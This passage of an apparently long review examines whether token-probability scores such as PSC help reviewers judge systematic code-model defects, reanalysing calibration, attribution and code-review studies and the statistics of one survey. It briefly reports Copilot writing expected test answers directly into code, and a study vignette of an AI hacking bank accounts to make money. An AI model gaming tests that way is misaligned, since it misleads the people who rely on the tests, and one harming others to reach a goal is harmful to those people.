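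BLEU and CodeBLEU are weak baselines here, since neither was designed to detect smells. The test also favours PSC because PSC and the severity label both depend on which tokens Pylint flagged. Velasco and colleagues called a piece of code severely affected if Pylint had flagged more than half of its tokens, and PSC averages over those flagged tokens. BLEU and CodeBLEU don't use this information. Severity in this sense also has little to do with recurrence, because a smell can fill most of a short function even if the model produces it only once.

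### What raises and lowers the score

The study then estimated how four factors affect the median PSC. Each estimate is an average change from a baseline, adjusted for code features such as length and nesting. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

| Factor | Comparison | Code scored | Example of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Five ways of choosing tokens against always taking the likeliest | Newly generated | Unused variable: +0.12 to +0.21 |
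| Size | Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters against 0.5 billion | Existing | Several statements on one line: +0.28 to +0.42 |
| Architecture | Three other 7-billion-parameter models against CodeLlama | Existing | Missing final newline: −0.25 to −0.55 |
| Prompt | Three fuller prompts against a minimal one | Existing | Missing final newline: −0.50 to −0.52 |

Velasco and colleagues conclude that prompts and architecture matter most and that model size matters little. They describe most of the size effects as close to zero, but those their table lists for ten types of code smell are nearly all positive and as large as many of the architecture effects. They also say that fuller prompts reduced the score for several statements on one line, but the table shows it rising by 0.10 to 0.15.

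The increase in PSC with model size can be explained without any increase in smells. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the token that comes next, and larger models generally do this better, on clean and smelly code alike. When models are scored on the same code, a better predictor will therefore tend to have a higher PSC, even though it could write fewer smells in its own code.

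Confidence scores are also hard to compare between architectures because different models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a name as a single token and another splits it into three, the last two pieces may be easy to predict and raise the second model's average confidence.

Only the decoding test used model-written code. The researchers cut each function in half, had CodeLlama complete it using six decoding methods, and scored the smells that lay entirely in the new half. They report how probable those smells were but not how many appeared under each method. Pylint had checked every completion, so they could have compared the scores with the counts. Neither of their studies shows that smells with a high PSC recur more often than those with a low PSC.

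### Two readings of a high probability

A reviewer who sees a high probability beside a line of code could take it as reassurance or as a warning. Most earlier research supports the reassuring reading, in which low probability marks a possible error. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects using a simple language model that predicts each token from the few around it. They measured improbability in bits per token, where each extra bit halves the probability. In small fixes, which removed at most two lines, the buggy lines were 1.67 to 1.80 bits more improbable than other lines, so their tokens were on average about a third as probable. Lines also became more probable after programmers fixed them.

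One of the bugs came from the Netty project, where a programmer called `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`. The same file used the correct name three times in similar places, so the wrong one stood out.

Improbability alone was a weak guide for reviewers. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by improbability and inspected the top 5%, they did only 17% better than choosing lines at random. After they adjusted for the type of line and how often each type had contained bugs, they did more than twice as well as random.

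PSC relies on the opposite reading, in which high probability on a flawed span marks a habit. Ray and colleagues also found a bug that fits this reading. A programmer had copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The language model assigned the faulty line a high probability because the original was already in the project, and it assigned the correct version a low one.

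The two readings are compatible because they apply at different stages of a review. Before anyone has checked a line, a low probability is a reason to look at it. Once Pylint has found a flaw there, the probability is useful only for judging whether the model is likely to repeat the flaw. A reviewer who still reads the score as a sign of whether the line is correct will see 0.9 beside an unused variable and conclude that the model was probably right.

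### Arbitrary and systematic errors

The same distinction appears in research on factual errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) separate arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, from errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. They designed their method to detect only the arbitrary errors.

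The method has the model answer a question about ten times and groups the answers by meaning. It then computes the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form this is

$$H=-\sum_c q_c\ln q_c$$

where *q*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*. One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. If six answers give the correct protein variant and four give a wrong one, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten are correct it is zero, but it is also zero if all ten give the same wrong answer.

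Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than the alternatives, with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help when a model's answers are systematically bad.

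*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence scores on self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 further samples. On two sets of factual questions, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. For token probability, the AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples, so it was bound to do poorly on errors defined by agreement. That definition doesn't explain the drop for token probability, which supports the idea behind PSC that models often give high probability to the errors they repeat.

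Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding signals from a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model may help less with code, because the models that Kordonsky and colleagues tested shared many of their recurring vulnerabilities.

### Semantic entropy for code

To apply semantic entropy to programs, researchers need a way to decide when two programs mean the same thing. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups programs by analysing how they would behave on whole classes of inputs, and declines to answer when the entropy is too high. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues had a language model judge whether two programs would always produce the same output. Their method had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for predicting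 which Python programs would fail their tests, and 0.63 to 0.70 for Java. It generates ten extra programs per request, though five worked almost as well. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains small classifiers to predict high or low entropy from a model's internal state, which avoids generating extra programs at the time of use.

These methods can't detect most code smells. A version of `mean_delay` with the unused `count` behaves exactly like one without it, so the methods put both in the same group. The failure on empty lists would put programs in different groups only if some samples handled empty lists correctly. If every sample failed, the entropy would be zero.

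For a flaw that a reviewer has already found, counting the samples that contain it makes an entropy score unnecessary.

### Calibration

Even a score that ranks outputs well can misstate how likely they are to be correct. A score is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often outputs are correct, so about 80% of outputs with 80% confidence should be correct. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested calibration for three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. One of their confidence measures was the average token probability, which has the same formula as the mean PSC but covers the model's whole output instead of a flawed span.

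Among thousands of single-line completions, those with an average probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. That is better than GPT-3.5's overall pass rate of about 33%, so the score carried some information, but it greatly overstated the chance of success. The researchers summarised such gaps as the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert\text{correct}_i-\text{confidence}_i\rvert$$

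which sorts *N* outputs into groups by confidence and averages the difference between the share that is correct and the average confidence, weighted by the number of outputs *n*<sub>i</sub> in each group. For the models' own probabilities it ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, where zero is perfect.

Codex's probabilities were well calibrated for predicting the next token, which it was trained to do. They were poorly calibrated when Spiess and colleagues treated them as the chance that a whole line would work.

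Adjusting the scores to match known results reduced the average error from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of that reduction did not make the scores more informative. If a score carries no information, the adjustment gives every output the average success rate, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between outputs. An adjustment fitted to one task can also fail on another. Spiess and colleagues fitted one to line completion, and it raised the average error from 0.08 to 0.54 when they applied it to writing whole functions.

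Later work has found better summaries than the average token probability. Lin and colleagues compared five scores across 14 models on repairing bugs, fixing vulnerabilities and responding to review comments, and the lowest token probability was the best calibrated. In their explanation, most tokens in a revision are trivial and a few decide whether it works. Bouchard and colleagues found something similar for new Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the lowest probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and the geometric mean had 0.58. In the five-token example, the exact span has an 8% chance, and the lowest probability, 0.10, is much closer to that than the mean, 0.78.

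Every such score may be less informative when a model plans before it writes. In Bjarnason and colleagues' Django example, once the plan had put the method in the wrong place, the model could have assigned high probability to every token of that method, even though the error occurred in only one of the two runs.

Models' confidence is also poorly calibrated for security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) generated 36,000 programs with three models and found that overconfidence was common. In realistic projects with many files, calibration was worse and the risk of high-confidence vulnerable code was greater. Some of the study's scores came from asking the model how confident it was. These self-reports are a different signal from PSC and no more dependable. In Bouchard and colleagues' Python tests, such self-reports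 had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.80.

All these studies concern whether code is correct or secure. For PSC, calibration would mean that smells with a score of 0.8 recur in about 80% of new programs. Velasco and colleagues did not test this, so a reviewer has no basis for reading the score as a recurrence rate.

### Access to token probabilities

PSC also depends on token probabilities, which a model's provider may not share. GPT-4's were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but available by the time the paper was published. Bouchard and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o and three Gemini 2.5 models, and Siddiq and colleagues for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Siddiq and colleagues could not get them for Qwen3-Coder-Next, even though its weights are public, because the service that hosted the model did not return them.

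These commercial models are all older than the current leading ones, and a provider can withhold the probabilities for a newer model even if it offered them for an earlier one. A service may also return probabilities only for text the model has just generated, which would be enough to score new code as the model writes it, but not to repeat the tests on existing functions.

Reviewers often see code days or weeks after a model wrote it. Unless the programmer's tools saved both the prompt and the probabilities, the reviewer would have to reconstruct them or score the code with another model. That score would describe the second model's predictions, not the tendencies of the model that wrote the code.

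## Can reviewers recognise a systematic defect without a score?

No published study appears to compare developers' unaided attributions with how often a model actually repeats each defect. The control group in Velasco and colleagues' 2026 experiment judged code smells without seeing a score, but the experiment had no recurrence counts to check their judgements against.

The nearest evidence comes from studies of related questions. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the bugs in a sample of model-written code into patterns, then surveyed practitioners to check that the patterns were relevant to them. But practitioners can be familiar with a bug that a particular model doesn't repeat. Experiments on how reviewers treat code they believe a model wrote, and on how well people work out where a machine tends to fail, are more useful.

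### Consistency, distinctiveness and consensus

In *The processes of causal attribution*, the psychologist Kelley (1973) proposed that people attribute an effect to whichever possible cause it varies with over time.

Suppose a colleague complains about a restaurant. Consistency is whether she complains each time she eats there. Distinctiveness is whether she complains only about this restaurant. Consensus is whether other diners complain too. If she complains every time and at every restaurant, while the other diners are happy, the cause is probably her. If she is happy everywhere else and the other diners also complain, the cause is probably the restaurant. If she has complained only once in many visits, something may have gone wrong that evening.

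A reviewer can ask the same questions about a defect, replacing the colleague with the model and the restaurant with the prompt.

| Cue | Question about the defect | What a single review offers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the model produce it again from the same prompt? | Nothing, because there is only one output |
| Distinctiveness | Does the model produce it only for this request? | At most, similar code elsewhere in the same change |
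| Consensus | Do other models or people produce it for the same request? | The reviewer's memory of other code |

Reviewers can't judge from a single review whether a defect is consistent, which is the most direct evidence that it is systematic. They can judge distinctiveness only slightly better, because several occurrences in one change may be copies of a single mistake, as in Cursor's quiz functions.

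Consensus is easier to judge from memory, but it can mislead reviewers. A defect that every model produces can still be systematic, like the 104 nonexistent package names that all five models in Churilov's study generated. In Kelley's theory, though, high consensus suggests that the situation is the cause, so a reviewer who thinks "anyone would make this mistake" may blame the task and treat the defect as an accident.

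McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the theory with written descriptions of 16 responses by other people, such as emotions and opinions. Some participants also learned whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low, while a control group read only the descriptions. All participants then said what had caused each response. A reviewer with one program is much like the control group, with little or none of this extra information. Even when people have all three cues, they use consensus least, according to Simply Psychology's overview, *Attribution Theory*.

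People may also guess at the cues they don't have. In *A closer examination of causal inference*, Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975) proposed that people expect cues to come in patterns, each indicating a particular kind of cause. The pattern that indicates the person is the cause includes both low consensus and high consistency. A reviewer who sees a mistake that no human would make might therefore assume that the model makes it every time, even after seeing it only once.

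### A label on human-written code

One program gives reviewers little evidence of whether a defect will recur, so they have to rely on what they already believe about models. With a provenance label, they know when to apply those beliefs. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how such a label affects a review. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years' experience in the software industry. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

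People had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers shortened the files and added faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, and some code smells. In two of each participant's four files, they labelled one or two passages as generated by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool that no participant could have used. They showed the same passages without labels to other participants, so that they could compare reviews of identical code.

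The study measured fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Longer fixation time means a reviewer spends longer processing the code, and shorter jumps suggest closer reading.

The label increased fixation time by an estimated 39% or so, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75% (0.33, from 0.09 to 0.56, on a logarithmic scale). The effect was negligible for passages that took little time to read, but on one 25-line passage the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

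The label made no clear difference to the length of the jumps (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only spent longer on it. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, though. A reviewer who reads the same lines twice will take more time with jumps of the same length, and may well catch something new on the second reading.

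Besides giving the code's supposed origin, the label quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced the passage, and the editor highlighted the passage in colour. The unlabelled versions had no prompt or highlighting. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having a description to check the code against, regardless of who wrote the code.

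The experiment also does not show whether the extra time was useful. The researchers did not score how many of the faults participants found, and they told participants beforehand that their performance would not be assessed.

### What reviewers expect models to get wrong

In interviews after the reviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed their criteria for labelled code, and how they changed them depended on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected few logical errors but more quality problems, such as code that didn't match the project's style. Those who trusted it less expected the model to misunderstand the prompt and produce logically incorrect code.

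A test manager with six years' experience expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI. A developer with two years' experience expected human errors to show up in automated tests, but thought AI-generated code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

Each of them may have been right about the tools they had used before, but they can't both be right about the same model. This experiment didn't use a model at all. If reviewers attribute defects according to such expectations, one will call a logical error systematic and another will call it incidental, regardless of which errors a model actually tends to repeat. Their answers would differ in response bias, even if neither reviewer had any sensitivity to the difference between systematic and incidental defects.

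Reviewers also explain what they see differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI wrote the code. One game developer said that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for it, but that the complexity would immediately stand out as odd in an AI-written function. Another participant blamed the request, saying AI usually makes mistakes when the prompt is unclear.

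### Earlier label experiments

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, ran a smaller experiment before AI coding assistants were in common use. Ten students each reviewed six fixes for past bugs in JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. Labels attributed three of the fixes to a person and the other three to jGenProg, a tool that repairs programs automatically. The labels were random. People had written four of the fixes and a tool the other two.

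The students accepted 60% of the machine-labelled fixes and 52% of the human-labelled ones, and spent about the same time on each (348 and 350 seconds). They rated the human-labelled fixes as more readable but the machine-labelled ones as better overall. None of the differences in acceptance, accuracy or time was statistically significant, but with only 60 reviews the study could easily have missed a real effect. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) did find that a change's apparent author affected reviews, with participants less likely to accept changes from machines.

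Bertram and colleagues also report that the students spent more time on the code when it had a human label and more time on the tests when it had a machine label. The paper reports F(1,5) = 2.149 with a *p*-value below 0.05 for this, but that F value corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.20. A separate test found that the students spent significantly more time reading the relevant code when it had a human label. The shift in attention may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

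In the third experiment, a language model really had written the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had GitHub Copilot write parts of three Java programs, using prompts designed to produce representative errors. They gave the same programs to 28 participants, mostly students, and told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised Copilot wrote it.

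Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others. This is the only one of the three experiments in which a label clearly improved performance. Knowing about language models also had the best chance of helping here, because a model had actually produced the bugs.

The result is not strong, however. Its *p*-value was 0.04, and the researchers made many other comparisons, several of which reached only 0.10. Participants could also use Copilot while they worked, and those who knew the code's origin seem to have used it more, about 11 times per task compared with 6 (*p* = 0.09). They may have fixed more bugs because they had more help rather than because they understood the model's mistakes better.

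### Strange mistakes and repeated ones

Participants in Tang and colleagues' study noticed that some of Copilot's mistakes were unlike those a person makes. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given lions feathers. In another task, it had written the expected answers to the sample tests directly into the code instead of computing them. One participant saw no reason why anyone would write code that way.

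Strange mistakes are not necessarily frequent. Tang and colleagues looked for prompts that produced errors and did not report how often Copilot made each mistake, so some could be rare.

One participant said that when a model writes several similar pieces of code, they tend to be "either all correct or all incorrect", and took this as a reason to trust repetitive code. But the pattern also means that a reviewer who finds an error in one piece should check the others. The reviewer can't tell from this pattern whether the error will appear in the next program.

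A strange mistake may also make a model seem worse than it is. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes lab experiments in which people assumed that tasks easy for humans are easy for AI, and so concluded too much when an AI failed at them. A reviewer who sees an error such as a lion with feathers may likewise expect mistakes throughout the model's code, even though the model may do well at many other tasks.

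### From one algorithm to another

People also extend one machine's failure to other machines. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this, with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

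The difference was about the same among people who had trained or worked in technology (5.30 and 4.78). In another experiment, participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

Participants saw algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 versus 4.46 on a seven-point similarity scale), and this difference accounted for most of the effect. Whether they thought the failure had an internal or an external cause did not help explain it. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms were likely to have little in common.

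These experiments concern different algorithms rather than one model repeating its own defects. They are most relevant when a team changes models and reviewers expect the new one to have the old one's defects. Whether they are right depends on the defect, because models share many recurring vulnerabilities but relatively few invented package names. The bias is modest, about half a point on the scale, and participants thought another person was fairly likely to make errors too.

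Reviewers may also blame the model for a fault in the request. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged that the AI had caused the outcome more than the user had, and they blamed it more. That seems fair, because the user had asked for nothing harmful. With code, however, the fault may be in the request, as with the departure times in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's task. A reviewer who blames the model could then easily mistake the resulting error for a systematic defect.

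### Finding a weakness from twenty examples

Someone who has seen many of a model's errors should be better at recognising its recurring errors than someone who has seen one. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a model that detects objects in photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, searched for "slices", groups of similar photographs on which the model made many errors. For comparison, the researchers also formed groups by choosing at random from all the photographs the model had got wrong.

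Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 photographs per slice. For each slice, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Of the 60 slices, 40 came from the two algorithms and 20 were random. Three students saw each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then checked the hypotheses on new samples of photographs that matched the descriptions. They counted a hypothesis as correct if

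$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{match}}>0.2$$

where *A*<sub>all</sub> is the model's accuracy on photographs of the object in general and *A*<sub>match</sub> its accuracy on those that match the description. A correct hypothesis therefore describes a group on which accuracy is more than 20 percentage points lower. For 44 of the hypotheses the researchers could not find at least 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to score.

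| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Across all three conditions, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and each gave a different one for 30%.

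Hypotheses that fitted more of the photographs in a slice were not more reliable. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was only 0.06. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses about the algorithms' slices.

The likely reason is that the algorithms look for errors, so a slice can leave out the photographs the model got right. Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 70% of all giraffe photographs, and also in 70% of those with the giraffe behind a fence (140 of 200). If an algorithm puts 20 of the 60 failures into one slice, the slice will contain only missed giraffes behind fences. A student will naturally conclude that fences are the problem, although they make no difference.

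A team that keeps a list of a model's defects can make the same mistake. Ten reports of a missing check on user input look systematic, but the list doesn't show how many programs included the check. The defect is systematic if the model wrote 20 programs that needed the check, but if it wrote 2,000, the rate is only 0.5%.

The students had to work out what the errors had in common, while a reviewer has a particular defect to judge. But the students had 20 examples to work from, and a reviewer often has only one.

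### Learning from feedback

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gave people feedback after every decision, whereas the students never found out whether their hypotheses were right. Online workers, 25 for each version of the experiment, played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Players who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, for no gain or loss. They had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

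In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned not to trust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more losses, the player worked out that the colour didn't matter and made no further mistakes.

Players could also learn a less regular pattern. When Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never about the others, the share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100% over the game. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, that share stayed close to 50%. This last version most resembles code review, where a model's systematic defects appear among many incidental ones.

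The payoffs may explain part of this result. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of the objects outside the pattern, accepting its answer on one of those objects earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. A player who understood the pattern might still have preferred the safe option. However, Bansal and colleagues left out the quarter of players with the lowest scores, so their results may overstate how well people learn.

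Players also did worse when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule or when the objects had more features. Code has far more features than a coloured shape, and its reviewers get much less feedback than the players did. A bug they miss may not be found for months, and even then they won't know whether the model would have produced it again. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

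*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI system and tell users how well it performs on particular kinds of cases, so that users don't have to work this out themselves. For a code-writing model, such a description could list its recurring defects and how often each appears.

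## What changed when developers were shown the score?

Velasco and colleagues introduced PSC in 2024 but left open whether the scores match what developers expect of a model and whether developers can use them in practice. Their 2026 study includes a first attempt to answer these questions, in which one group of developers judged code smells with the score displayed and another group judged the same smells without it. This appears to be the only experiment to test whether a confidence signal changes developers' judgments about whether a model's defect is systematic.

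### The participants and the survey

Velasco and colleagues emailed the survey to about 110 people in universities and industry and encouraged them to share it. They chose people with experience in both machine learning and software engineering because they wanted informed opinions more than a representative sample. Participants had to be at least 21, know Python and have some familiarity with tools such as GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The invitation did not reveal the study's specific aims.

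Forty-nine people responded, 25 to the control version of the survey and 24 to the treatment version. The researchers discarded 13 incomplete or poor-quality responses, which left 18 in each group.

Participants first answered questions about their job, programming experience and use of language models. They then saw five Python snippets, each with one smell that Pylint had detected. The control group saw the code and a written description of the smell, and the treatment group also saw the snippet's PSC. Finally, participants said how much they trusted model-written code in general and whether they wanted automated smell detection in their work, but the paper gives no results for these final questions.

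This invented function contains all five of the smells in the survey:

```python
def first_delay(list, carrier, seen=[]):
    total = sum(list)
    seen.append(list[0])
    return "First delay: %d minutes" % seen[0]
```

The variable `total` (W0612) and the argument `carrier` (W0613) are never used. Inside the function, the name `list` hides Python's built-in `list` (W0622). The last line builds its text with an old notation instead of an f-string, the newer one Pylint recommends (C0209).

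The most harmful of the five is `seen=[]` (W0102, a dangerous default value). Python creates that list once and reuses it on every call, so the second call to `first_delay` reports the delay from the first.

### What the developers had to judge

After each snippet, both groups answered three questions. The attribution question was how likely it was that the smell "was introduced systematically or intentionally by the model (rather than being accidental)". The importance question was how important it was to review or fix the smell in a real codebase, "considering the potential risk of similar issues reappearing in the future". The last question was how confident they were in their judgment about the smell.

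The treatment group had two more questions, which asked whether the score had influenced their judgement and how.

Velasco and colleagues tested both versions of the survey on four doctoral students who were not involved in the research, and used their feedback to revise the layout, the questions and the explanation of PSC. The researchers say they also controlled for the order in which material appeared and kept the wording of the questions the same for everyone. Two of the researchers independently sorted the written comments into themes, then agreed on a final set.

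### The fifteen comparisons

Three questions about each of five snippets give 15 comparisons between the groups. For each comparison, Velasco and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the ratings. The test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, making 18 × 18 = 324 pairs. A pair adds 1 to U if the member of the first group gave the higher rating, ½ if the two ratings are equal, and 0 otherwise. If the score makes no difference, U should be close to 162, half the number of pairs. Values far from 162 indicate a difference.

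The table shows each U value with its *p*-value in brackets.

| Smell | Attribution | Importance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old string notation (C0209) | 138 (0.437) | 154 (0.726) | 136 (0.393) |
| Dangerous default (W0102) | 186.5 (0.429) | 130 (0.863) | 172 (0.751) |
| Unused argument (W0613) | 162 (1) | 84.5 (0.034) | 67.5 (0.002) |
| Unused variable (W0612) | 89 (0.002) | 113.5 (0.422) | 153 (0.771) |
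| Redefined built-in (W0622) | 230 (0.026) | 78.5 (0.021) | 167 (0.881) |

Five comparisons have a *p*-value below 0.05. According to Velasco and colleagues, participants who saw the score thought fixing the unused argument was more important and were more confident in their judgement of it. They were also more likely to call the unused variable systematic, and they gave the redefined built-in higher ratings for both attribution and importance.

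In written comments, some participants said they had used the score to confirm a concern or adjust a priority. High scores made a smell seem more urgent, and low scores were reassuring. Velasco and colleagues add that the score helped participants reassess their first judgements, especially when a smell was subtle or unfamiliar. They don't quote any comments or say how many participants made each point. The survey didn't record the treatment group's judgements before showing them the score, so the only evidence of reassessment is the participants' own accounts.

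Velasco and colleagues conclude that seeing PSC helped participants identify smells as introduced by the model, prioritise them and evaluate them with more confidence, with effects that varied by type of smell. The first claim does not match the survey question, because the researchers told participants that the model had introduced the smell and asked only whether it had done so systematically.

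Velasco and colleagues say in the abstract on the conference website that practitioners found the scores "useful and actionable". But the questions in the paper were about whether the score influenced a judgement, which a useless score can also do.

### How many of the five results could be chance?

If there were no real effects, 15 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce 0.75 false positives on average (15 × 0.05). If the tests were also independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false positive.

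The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. Only the two results with *p* = 0.002 pass, which are attribution for the unused variable and confidence for the unused argument. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The same two results pass, because the third-smallest *p*-value, 0.021, is above 0.05/13 (about 0.0038). Velasco and colleagues applied no such correction and treated all five results as significant.

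The other three results are still some evidence of an effect. If the treatment version changed nothing, 15 independent tests would produce five or more results below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time. These tests are not independent, since the same 36 people supplied all the ratings, and this makes clusters of false positives more likely than the calculation assumes. Five is still a lot, so something about the treatment version probably did change some answers, but at most two of the changes can be identified with any certainty.

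### A *p*-value that does not fit

One of those two is itself doubtful, because its U value and *p*-value do not match. The *p*-value comes from a standardised distance between U and its expected value:

$$z=\frac{\left|U-\frac{n_1n_2}{2}\right|-0.5}{\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2(N+1)}{12}\left(1-\frac{\sum (t^3-t)}{N^3-N}\right)}}$$

*n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the group sizes, *N* is their total, and *t* is the number of participants who gave a particular rating. The sum runs over all the ratings. The bracket at the end corrects for ties. It equals 1 if no two people give the same rating and gets smaller as more people do. The 0.5 is a small correction for U changing in steps. The Python library SciPy makes both corrections by default.

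With 18 people in each group and no ties, the denominator is 31.6. For the unused variable, U is 89, so *z* is 72.5/31.6 = 2.29 and the *p*-value is 0.022. Ties would lower the *p*-value, but the bracketed term would have to fall below 0.58 for it to reach 0.002. That requires at least 27 of the 36 participants to have given the same rating.

No other comparison in the attribution and confidence columns suggests such agreement. The reported *p*-values imply a bracket between about 0.85 and 0.93 in eight of the other nine, which is normal for a rating scale with a handful of options. The ninth has a *p*-value of 1, so its bracket can't be calculated. With ties in that range, a U of 89 would give a *p*-value between 0.013 and 0.017, which is not significant after either correction.

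Participants may have agreed unusually closely about the unused variable. The *p*-value of 0.002 could also be a copying error, since the row directly above it in the published table has the same value. The paper's text repeats the figure, but that figure may have been copied from the table.

The confidence result for the unused argument is the only one of the 15 results that passes a correction for multiple tests whether or not its *p*-value is calculated with ties. Its U of 67.5 gives a *p*-value of 0.003 without ties and about 0.002 with the usual number of ties.

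### Missing ratings of importance

The importance column has a different problem, which is that the reported *p*-values don't match the U values in any row. For the dangerous default, U is 130 and the reported *p*-value is 0.863. A *p*-value that high means the groups barely differed, so U should be very close to its expected value, which is 162 with 18 people in each group. A U of 130 gives a *p*-value of at most 0.319, and ties would only reduce it.

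The numbers make sense if some participants did not answer. Groups of 15 and 18 would give 270 pairs and an expected value of 135, which is close to 130. The table repeats this check for the other smells, and its last column gives one pair of group sizes that would produce the reported *p*-value with an ordinary number of ties.

| Smell | U for importance | Reported *p* | Highest possible *p* with 18 and 18 | Sizes that would fit |
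|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old string notation | 154 | 0.726 | 0.812 | 16 and 18 |
| Dangerous default | 130 | 0.863 | 0.319 | 15 and 18 |
| Unused argument | 84.5 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 16 and 18 |
| Unused variable | 113.5 | 0.422 | 0.129 | 15 and 18 |
| Redefined built-in | 78.5 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 16 and 18 |

Four of the five reported values are higher than is possible when comparing two groups of 18 participants. The value for the old string notation is below its limit, but if all 36 participants had answered, at least 28 of them would have had to give the same rating to produce it. Missing answers are therefore the more likely explanation there too.

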